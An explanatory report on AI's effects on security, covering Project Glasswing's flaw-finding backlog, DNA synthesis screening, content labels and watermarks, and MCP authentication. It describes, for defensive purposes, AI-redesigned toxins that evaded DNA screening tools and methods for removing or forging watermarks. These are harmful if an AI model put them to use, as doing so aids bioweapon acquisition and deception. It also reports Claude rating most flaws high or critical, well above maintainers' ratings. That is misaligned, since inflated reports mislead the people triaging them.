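At the start of 2025, AI models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test. In 2026 they found over 85%, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so they could find flaws in their own code before attackers had a similar model. It later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

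In the first month, the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

More discoveries mean more fixes for users to install. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, put over five times as many fixes as usual into one release. The number of known flaws a company has open is roughly the rate at which fixes arrive multiplied by the average time it takes to install one. A company that receives one important fix a month and takes two months to install each has about two open flaws. If fixes arrive five times as often, it has about ten, unless it keeps the number at two by cutting the installation time to 12 days. Software makers can help by combining many fixes in one update, as Palo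 Alto Networks did, so that customers test and install only once.

### How many flaws have been fixed

Outsiders can't see most of the repairs that partners make to their own products. The public record covers Anthropic's separate search of open-source software. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and Anthropic's first report on the project. The November figures come from the dashboard's latest version (Anthropic, 2026).

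| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate of fixing, clearing the 4,458 that remain would take almost four years. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some of these flaws aren't worth fixing and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers release unannounced. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that average presumably leaves out unfixed flaws, and maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported.

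VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower total of 217 fixes, with only 15 added since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a fix has come out, whether or not the maintainer replied. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

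It is also unclear how many of the 37,966 are real. Outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of them. But the confirmed flaws include duplicates and ones the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, and the firms haven't reviewed the other five sixths. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected to the early results because Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check them. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws as their disclosure periods ended.

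Maintainers' experiences differ sharply. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours in May checking five flaws that Mythos had labelled as confirmed, and was left with one, of low severity. Of 34 later reports on curl that have been published, the project rejected 19 because they did not describe security flaws, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine. By contrast, the maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing software, received 372 reports in one batch and found no false alarms (pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*).

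### Who benefits from early access

Ee and Kraprayoon argue for giving defenders a strong model first, an approach they call "differential access". Developers can then find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability, and one repair by the maker of a common product protects everyone who installs it. Differential access includes keeping the ability from attackers as well as actively helping defenders use it.

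Defenders had a short head start. By October, six months after Project Glasswing began, the best open-weight model scored just below Mythos Preview on the UK government's hacking tests. Defenders lacked the model for part of that time. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos for everyone for nearly three weeks. CISA had obtained full access only in June, according to Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*.

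Early access is least useful to organisations that can't act on the flaws a model finds. A hospital or water company usually can't repair the software it buys, and may not have the staff to supervise a new security tool. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that such organisations have survived with weak security partly because skilled human attackers were scarce, and that cheap AI attacks could remove that protection. Security companies have little reason to build products for small customers with unusual equipment, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for suitable tools and for engineers who can install them on site. One US programme is already spending more than $40 million on systems that find and fix flaws in hospital equipment.

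Maintainers have the opposite problem, because they can write the fixes but receive too many reports. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down. In October, Anthropic launched a scanning service that sends unreviewed reports to volunteers' projects as soon as the AI produces them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service only for those keeping up with the serious flaws they already know about. The service can therefore help those projects fix flaws faster, but it does little for the rest. Since late October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, which spares its maintainers from handling them confidentially but gives attackers the same information.

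Severity ratings can help maintainers decide which flaws to fix first, but not if nearly every flaw is rated urgent. According to an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories.

### Can AI write the fixes too?

AI could relieve maintainers if it repaired flaws as well as it finds them. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Anthropic has since reported that customers of its AI tool Claude Security fixed over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers had managed. It attributes the difference mostly to companies fixing code they own, without having to go through a volunteer. The figure doesn't show how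 many of the fixes later needed correcting.

The single maintainer of radare2, who works on it as a hobby, fixed about 200 of the 372 flaws in four days with the help of several AI models. This would hardly have been possible without the models, though the maintainer's employer also allowed two weeks of paid time for the work. Anthropic had included a proposed fix with each report, but many needed reworking. Some removed the symptom but left the cause in place. Others did not account for how the program was meant to work, or left similar mistakes in nearby code.

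An automated test can confirm that the original attack no longer works, but somebody who understands the program still has to judge whether the fix is complete and harmless. The search for related mistakes also created more work by expanding the 372 reports into roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign.

This is one maintainer's experience, and models are improving quickly. Even perfect fixes would shorten only the middle of the process, since a hospital would still have to test and install them. Ee and Kraprayoon propose developing AI tools for testing and installation too, including tools that track an organisation's equipment and help decide what to update.

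### The warnings and the autumn's attacks

On 22 June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They urged organisations to install security updates promptly, limit access to important systems and prepare for break-ins.

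More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, issued a similar warning in an open letter in August. They said defenders had limited time, and asked AI companies to give the operators of critical infrastructure money, training and access to their best models. The letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products.

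The attacks came roughly when the agencies had said they would. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that attackers were combining freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but the agency saw no new kinds of weakness. It judged that good security practice would have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen.

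The warnings were therefore right about the timing, but the autumn's attacks didn't depend on the obscure flaws that Mythos was finding. VulnCheck has found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, though it could also mean that reporting flaws privately worked. Most of the victims needed protections that had been available for years, such as prompt updates and better control of passwords and access keys, which software makers can't install for their customers.

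The NCSC's evidence covers only the attacks that organisations noticed and reported. The current tools are easy to detect because they generate so much suspicious activity, but the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

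A week later the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability". Two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, in which the designers had planted no flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency told organisations to connect less equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours. In Verizon's figures, 85% of urgent flaws were still unfixed after a month. Products that update themselves can come close to the new target, but most other equipment can be disconnected from the internet faster than it can be fixed.

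## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could ask one of them for part of a dangerous virus. To catch such orders, a company can check whether the sequence comes from a known pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. An industry group adopted common checks in 2009, but many companies still don't screen, or screen badly. In November 2026 the US government announced that researchers it funds will have to buy from companies that screen orders. No US statute requires companies to screen orders from other customers.

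The screening software can improve much faster than that. In 2023, researchers found that AI could redesign toxins so that the software missed them, and they developed and distributed a fix within ten months.

### Making DNA to order

A researcher who wants to study a protein needs DNA that carries the instructions for it. They send the sequence to a synthesis company as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, each standing for one nucleotide. The company builds the molecule and ships it within days, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes. An order for a whole gene typically costs $70 to $210.

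The price comes from IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the most detailed recent account of the industry. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds screening projects, so they have a stake in the subject. By their count, about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU.

A virus is little more than genetic code in a protein shell, and the code of many dangerous viruses is public. In 2002, microbiologists built poliovirus from its sequence, which showed that someone might be able to make a virus without having a sample of it. The work cost $300,000, and the equivalent DNA now costs under $1,000.

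Turning DNA into a working virus still takes skill, but AI may be making that skill less scarce. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped fund, 153 novices did laboratory work for eight weeks, some with access to language models from mid-2025, which are now well over a year old. The models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, but the novices who had them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks.

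So far the danger is mostly potential. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. In Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, says the number of people who have tried to order malicious proteins is "close to zero".

### Checking the sequence and the customer

Screening software compares each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. It usually compares the encoded protein as well as the DNA, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the match is close enough, the company investigates the order further, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. The company also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is genuine and whether their stated purpose makes sense.

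The second check matters because many alarming orders are legitimate. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once built a synthetic Ebola virus to quickly test whether treatments in use would work.

Companies also have to decide which sequences count as dangerous. Governments keep lists of regulated organisms, but these lists don't show which parts of the organisms' DNA are harmful, and many genes in a deadly bacterium also occur in harmless ones. An industry-backed consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. Until governments adopt such a standard, two companies can screen carefully and still flag different orders.

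### What one unscreened company does to the rest

A buyer refused by one company can try another. Writers for IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their shared office without answering any questions. Screening therefore looks like a weakest-link case.

The paper disagrees, arguing that a buyer who can't tell which companies screen risks being reported with every order, and that this deters some people from trying. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it.

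They also modelled a buyer who keeps trying until they succeed, give up or are arrested. A simplified version shows how this works. Let c be the share of companies that screen, e the chance that a screening company catches the order, and r the chance that a refusal ends the buyer's attempts. A buyer who picks companies at random gets through on any one attempt with probability 1 − ce. With probability ce(1 − r), the company refuses and the buyer starts again. The chance of eventually succeeding is therefore

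P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

If screening companies catch 90% of dangerous orders, the results are:

| Share of companies that screen | Buyer succeeds, if half of refusals end the attempt | Buyer succeeds, if a tenth do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

Refusing orders achieves little unless somebody also reports the buyer. P is 100% at every level of coverage in the table if no refusal ends the attempt, or if the buyer can identify a company that doesn't screen.

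In IFP's fuller model, which adds deterrence, coverage makes little difference until it passes 50–60% of companies, after which the risk falls quickly. IFP's target is for more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, though it does not present that figure as a threshold. The model needs estimates of how many people would be deterred or arrested, and there have been so few real attempts that there is hardly any evidence for either. The comparison with LoJack is also too favourable to screening, because a car thief steals repeatedly for a living and will eventually pick a car fitted with it, whereas somebody planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once.

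### What "80% of the industry" counts

Members of the industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), must screen their customers and check orders for double-stranded DNA against a shared database. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* says the consortium has grown to include "roughly 80% of the industry". The blog post *More Than Just A, T, C, and G* says 80% of orders, which is probably the same figure.

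The 80% is plausible as a share of sales, since the IGSC's members include the biggest firms, but it can't be a share of companies. Diggans, who chairs the IGSC, told a Microsoft Research podcast in 2025 that it had more than 40 members in 10 countries. Even if every member made gene-length DNA, that would be only about a fifth of the 200 companies. A share of sales is also a poor measure of how easily a buyer could find a company outside the group.

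Membership is also an imperfect guide to screening. Some companies screen without joining, so the share that screens is probably above a fifth, but some that claim to screen do it poorly. A 2025 study suggested that many companies had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, but according to IFP, several unpublished tests, including one its authors worked on, support the general conclusion.

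If the estimate of a fifth is roughly right, reaching four fifths in three to four years would take a growth rate k of 0.7 to 0.9 a year, similar to HTTPS in its fastest years of growth. The IGSC took about sixteen years to reach the first fifth.

### Why some companies stay out

Most of the benefit of screening goes to people who never buy DNA. British researchers estimate that compulsory screening in the UK would bring society £3.50 for every £1 spent, mainly by preventing pandemics. A company that screens pays its part of the cost but gets almost none of that return. If somebody misused DNA it had sold, investigators might never trace the DNA back to the company, because many companies don't keep adequate records.

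Screening is harder to spread than the internet protocols because a DNA company gains nothing extra when its competitors start screening, so adoption has no tipping point. Not screening may even become more profitable as more companies screen, because those that don't will attract customers who dislike delays and questions. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, objects to relying on each company "voluntarily choosing safety over revenue" (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

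Companies that make synthetic DNA can now screen orders with free software, so its price is no longer a reason not to screen. SecureDNA checks orders automatically without exposing customers' designs. The Common Mechanism, from the non-profit IBBIS, is open source, and a company can run it on its own computers. SecureDNA's developers suggest in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that free screening could persuade governments to require it where they have held back for fear of putting their own companies at a disadvantage.

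Checking customers is the larger expense. One study put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer, or 7–20% of the price of a typical gene. With AI assistance, the cost fell to $1.18, under 2% of the price, and the checks were at least as accurate. But even free checks wouldn't give a company a reason to turn away a paying customer.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so there is no order for a DNA supplier to screen. The machine's manufacturer can still build in a check. US guidance from 2023 asked manufacturers to verify their customers and have their machines screen each sequence before making it, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

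Few of these machines exist today, but they are likely to spread and to make longer sequences. Building screening into new models is much easier than adding it later to thousands of machines already in use. Yet in November, as far as Monrad, Janika and Tessa could tell, nobody anywhere was working full-time on securing the machines (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

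The US health department first published screening guidance in 2010, as voluntary good practice. In April 2024 the White House released OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI. The framework would require anyone with federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from companies that screened. This made grants conditional on compliance, much as medical journals had made publication conditional on registering trials.

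The framework had some effect abroad. At least one German company adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants. But companies only had to declare that they screened, and later tests found that some of them did it badly.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days on research the government doesn't fund (ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025)). The replacement came 15 months late. In the meantime, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), uncertainty about the future of screening gave companies little reason to invest in it.

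NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new US policy, which came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that NIST has tested, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop DNA synthesisers must block any job that an approved tool hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

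Independent testing and penalties are the main improvements on the 2024 framework. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises reporting by *Science*, describes experts' reactions as favourable but cautious. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that buyers could avoid the checks by ordering sequences too short to be covered. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy leaves existing benchtop machines in use, since it only encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

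CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the policy also requires the government to publish a list of approved suppliers. Researchers need the list to know where they can buy. But IFP had warned against such public lists because a malicious buyer can use them to see which companies to avoid. Unlisted companies may still screen, so the buyer can't be sure of escaping screening by ordering from one.

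### What the law requires in late 2026

The new policy doesn't apply to DNA bought with private money. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everybody, but one that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to start screening. A later administration can also change the policy without asking Congress.

Congress could close these gaps. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for such a law, as did leaders of American DNA makers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening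 and Recordkeeping* (2026)). DNA makers that already screen have a reason to support a law, since it would impose the same costs on competitors that don't.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US health department guidance, 2010, revised 2023 | Voluntary; the new policy will replace the relevant parts |
| US framework for federally funded research, April 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 |
| US national policy for federally funded research, November 2026 | Issued; takes effect in stages until October 2027 |
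| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Not passed by mid-November 2026 |
| EU Biotech Act, which includes screening | Proposed, as of June 2026 |
| Compulsory screening in the UK | A government priority but not yet a requirement, as of June 2026 |
| New Zealand's screening legislation | Introduced, as of June 2026 |

The two US bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

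*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want access to American customers. The German company's decision is a small example. The effect would presumably be weakest on companies that sell mostly within their own countries, and China has more gene-length DNA makers than any other country.

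### Redesigned toxins and a ten-month repair

Screening software looks for resemblance to known sequences. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft asked whether AI could defeat it by changing a toxic protein's building blocks while trying to preserve its shape, and perhaps its effect. They generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin on a computer. Two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the versions through their screening systems, which did not detect them.

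The researchers treated the problem like a newly discovered software flaw and kept it secret while they worked on a fix. They consulted Microsoft's security staff and followed the methods of computer emergency response teams. Jacob Beal, whose company makes one of the screening tools, recalls asking who could safely be told. The group decided that anyone with the skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to know about it.

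The group then tested four screening tools on about 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins. The tools flagged nearly all the originals but missed many of the redesigns, and one missed more than 75% of the potential toxins (*Science* news story, *Made-to-order bioweapons?*). After three of the four were updated (Schneier, 2025, *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*), the tools detected an average of 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work like the originals (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*).

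According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the repair took ten months, and the team sent it to DNA companies around the world. The team's paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the discovery.

The before and after figures aren't directly comparable, since the 75% is one tool's miss rate and the 97% is an average over several tools. The researchers also used computer predictions to judge which versions were likely to work, without making any of the toxins. In later laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way didn't reliably keep their function. The real danger in 2023 may therefore have been smaller than the number of missed sequences suggests.

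Even so, the design tools were open source before anybody tested the screening software against them, so the frontier lag was effectively zero and the defenders had no head start. The ten months were safe only because nobody hostile appears to have tried the same thing.

The repair has held up reasonably well. In a follow-up that broke redesigned proteins into smaller fragments, two of four updated tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade (Horvitz 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Schneier still expects AI to improve faster at designing dangerous proteins than at detecting them. Monrad and colleagues, who have promoted screening for years, now say that AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate without further repairs. They also say they would give screening a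 lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

Google DeepMind has tried putting an invisible mark in AI-designed proteins, which could help screening companies judge whether a sequence is safe. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes this as a proof of concept. A mark can't identify proteins from design tools that don't add one.

### Better tools or more companies

The repair was quick because it depended on a small group of people who wanted it to succeed. They were the makers of the screening tools, who sell them or give them away, and the DNA companies that had already decided to screen. The repair couldn't help companies that don't screen, because they have no tool to update.

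Suppose 40 of the 200 companies screen with tools that catch 97% of redesigned toxins, and a buyer picks a company at random. The chance of catching the order is 19%. Perfect tools would raise it to 20%, while persuading another 40 companies to use the existing tools would raise it to 39%. IFP similarly argues that a malicious buyer doesn't need AI as long as some companies don't screen at all.

In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange argues that "the tool isn't the defence" and wants developers to check that defenders need a new tool and can use it. Those checks aren't enough for DNA screening, because the companies that matter most can already get a free tool and have a commercial reason not to use it. The new US policy changes that incentive only for companies that want federally funded customers.

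## Three AI safety measures that depend on wide adoption: content labels, agent identification and chip verification

Free software wasn't enough to get every DNA company to screen its orders. Three proposals for making AI safer have a similar problem. Much of the technology exists, but it does little until many companies use it. Content labels show whether a picture, video or text came from an AI model. Agent identification lets a website check which AI agent is visiting and who is responsible for it. Chip verification shows where powerful AI chips are, and might eventually show what they are computing.

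None of the three is close to wide adoption. In an audit in late 2025, five large platforms labelled only 30% of AI-generated test posts. Some widely used agents imitate ordinary web browsers instead of identifying themselves. Nvidia's location tool monitors a little over 100,000 chips, although the company has sold millions.

### Signing a picture

The main standard for labels comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its labels can record which camera took a picture, which programs edited it and whether AI was involved, as PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) explains.

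A camera that supports the standard computes a short fingerprint of each picture, adds details such as the date, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against the camera's certificate and compute the fingerprint again. If somebody has changed the picture, the fingerprints won't match. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed record, which refers back to the camera's.

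A valid signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, because someone could photograph a fake picture on a screen. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution tries to detect this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional. Nikon had a more serious problem in September 2025. A photographer found that one of its cameras would sign a picture from another source if the user combined it with a new exposure, and Nikon had to revoke the certificates it had issued.

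The label is also easy to lose. It is stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot does not copy it, and many websites delete such data when they compress an upload.

### Hiding a watermark

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, so it can survive when somebody copies the content without its metadata. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a simple version for text in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the model more likely to choose a green token.

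Readers don't notice, but somebody with the key can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, usually between 93 and 107 will be green. The probability of 140 or more being green by chance is less than one in a hundred million. For 14 or more in a 20-token message, it is about 6%, so short texts are much harder to identify.

Rewording a text can remove its watermark. Image watermarks are designed to survive cropping and compression, but researchers have removed several kinds by having another AI model redraw the picture. People can also forge watermarks. In 2024, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed that an attacker could learn to imitate some text watermarks for under $50. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually delete the step that adds the watermark.

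### From the camera to the viewer

A label helps a viewer only if a camera or AI generator adds it, every program along the way keeps it, and the platform shows it. Suppose 80% of AI-generated pictures start with a label, half of those labels remain after editing and uploading, and platforms show half of the remaining labels. Viewers would see a label on only 20% of the pictures.

Camera makers have moved slowly. Leica released the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in October 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in August 2025, signs every ordinary photo by default. Sony co-chairs the C2PA coalition, but as of December 2026 its service for photographers covers still images but not video. PetaPixel lists Apple among the companies now engaging with the effort. If Apple turned signing on by default, it would probably add more signed pictures than all the specialist camera makers combined.

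AI generators label their output inconsistently. OpenAI has attached C2PA data to its images since early 2024, and Google uses both C2PA and its own watermark, SynthID. But when Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025, only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking.

Platforms were the weakest part of the chain in tests that journalists ran in October 2025. Indicator, a publication about online deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which correctly labelled 30% of them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and they had to open the description to find out. Some platforms may have improved since. TikTok, for example, announced in July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The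 News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

Platforms also label genuine photographs by mistake. Vít's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* describes photographers who find an "AI info" notice on pictures they simply took. Labels can mislead even when they are correct. In August 2026 the technology writer Mike Masnick objected that notices showing only that somebody used AI do not distinguish a person who needed help writing in a second language from a person spreading lies.

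### What a missing label means

People who want to deceive won't label their fakes, so viewers need to know what to make of a picture without a label. The answer depends on how many genuine pictures have one. Let f be the share of news pictures that are fake and s the share of genuine ones with a camera signature. If no fake has a signature, the chance that an unsigned picture is fake is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s))

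If a tenth of the pictures are fake, the results are:

| Share of genuine pictures with a signature | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

Until around nine tenths of genuine pictures have signatures, a missing signature is weak evidence of a fake. Ozment and Schechter found the same problem with unsigned messages. A newspaper can benefit at any level of adoption, because it can sign its own photographs to prove where they came from.

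That second use is becoming more important. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, argues that people expected C2PA to expose fakes, but it is increasingly used to prove that genuine footage is genuine, because AI now makes video that viewers can't tell from the real thing. The article draws on the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster and notes that Japanese broadcasters can't carry C2PA data in their television signal.

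Content labels arrived after realistic fakes. Face-swapped videos began to spread in 2017, and C2PA published its first full specification for labels in January 2022. In March 2023, seven months before Leica released a camera that labels its photos, an AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket fooled many people. Labels can now only limit the continuing damage. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), in *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*, doubt that labels alone can do even that, because people still have to decide what to believe.

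### New legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output, including text, so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed more time for generators already on the market. According to Masnick, the rules have already led Anthropic to watermark text from its models.

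California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. From August 2026, it requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in their generators' output and offer a free tool to detect it. From January 2027, large platforms must show provenance data to users and must not knowingly remove it. From 2028, camera and phone makers must offer a way to sign pictures on new devices.

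The 2027 duty could make the most difference. Many labels disappear when users upload pictures, and a few companies control the platforms where this happens. If they comply, the share of labels that reach viewers could rise within months. Getting genuine pictures signed will take longer, because billions of existing phones don't sign them and people keep phones for years. Neither law can do much about someone who makes fakes at home with an open-weight model.

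Compulsory labels could also expose people who need to stay anonymous. Masnick retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker secretly passes footage of corporate wrongdoing to journalists. Her editing software, which supports C2PA, asked for her name, email address and country at installation. If the software puts those details in the label, the footage could identify her even though she never used AI. Software makers could avoid this problem by recording how a file was made without recording who made it. WITNESS supports transparency rules in general.

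### How AI agents got a common protocol

An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as booking a flight or changing a company's files, so it needs connections to other software. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections. An online calendar company, for example, can run an MCP server that lists actions such as adding an appointment. The agent's software gives the list to the model, the model chooses an action, and the software sends the request to the server.

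Without a common format, connecting 10 AI applications to 100 services takes 1,000 separate integrations. With MCP, it takes 110, because each application and each service has to support the protocol only once. A new service immediately works with every application that already supports MCP, and a new application immediately works with every service that does.

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, four months after its release, and Google said in April that it would follow. When Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation in December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software for building with MCP. These figures don't show what share of potential users had adopted MCP, and automated systems download the same software many times, but MCP still grew very fast in its first thirteen months.

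Security spread more slowly. The first version of MCP had no standard way for a server to check who was sending a request. The March 2025 version added one, based on the existing OAuth system, but left it optional. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers open to the internet and examined 119 of them. All 119 revealed their list of tools without requiring a password or key.

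Later that year another security company, Astrix, studied the code of more than 5,000 open-source MCP servers. It found that 88% needed a credential, but 53% relied on fixed keys, which a thief can use until somebody replaces them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which gives each application limited permissions that the user can cancel. Both surveys are more than a year old, and both companies sell security products. Even so, it makes sense that developers adopted the protocol more readily than authentication, because a connection can't work without the protocol but works equally well without authentication until somebody abuses it.

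### Who is responsible for an agent?

Authentication usually shows whose account an agent is using, but it may not show which agent it is, who built it, or how it behaved in safety tests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling this gap with agent infrastructure, meaning shared systems outside the agents that govern how they deal with people, companies and other agents.

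The proposed systems would do three jobs. Suppose an agent orders a hundred laptops from an online shop when its user wanted one. An identifier would let the shop trace the agent to the company or person responsible, and a certificate could show that somebody had tested the agent, much as web certificates confirm that a site controls its domain name. A separate channel for agents would let the shop set stricter limits for them than for human customers. After the mistake, an incident report would warn other shops, and a rollback system would cancel the order.

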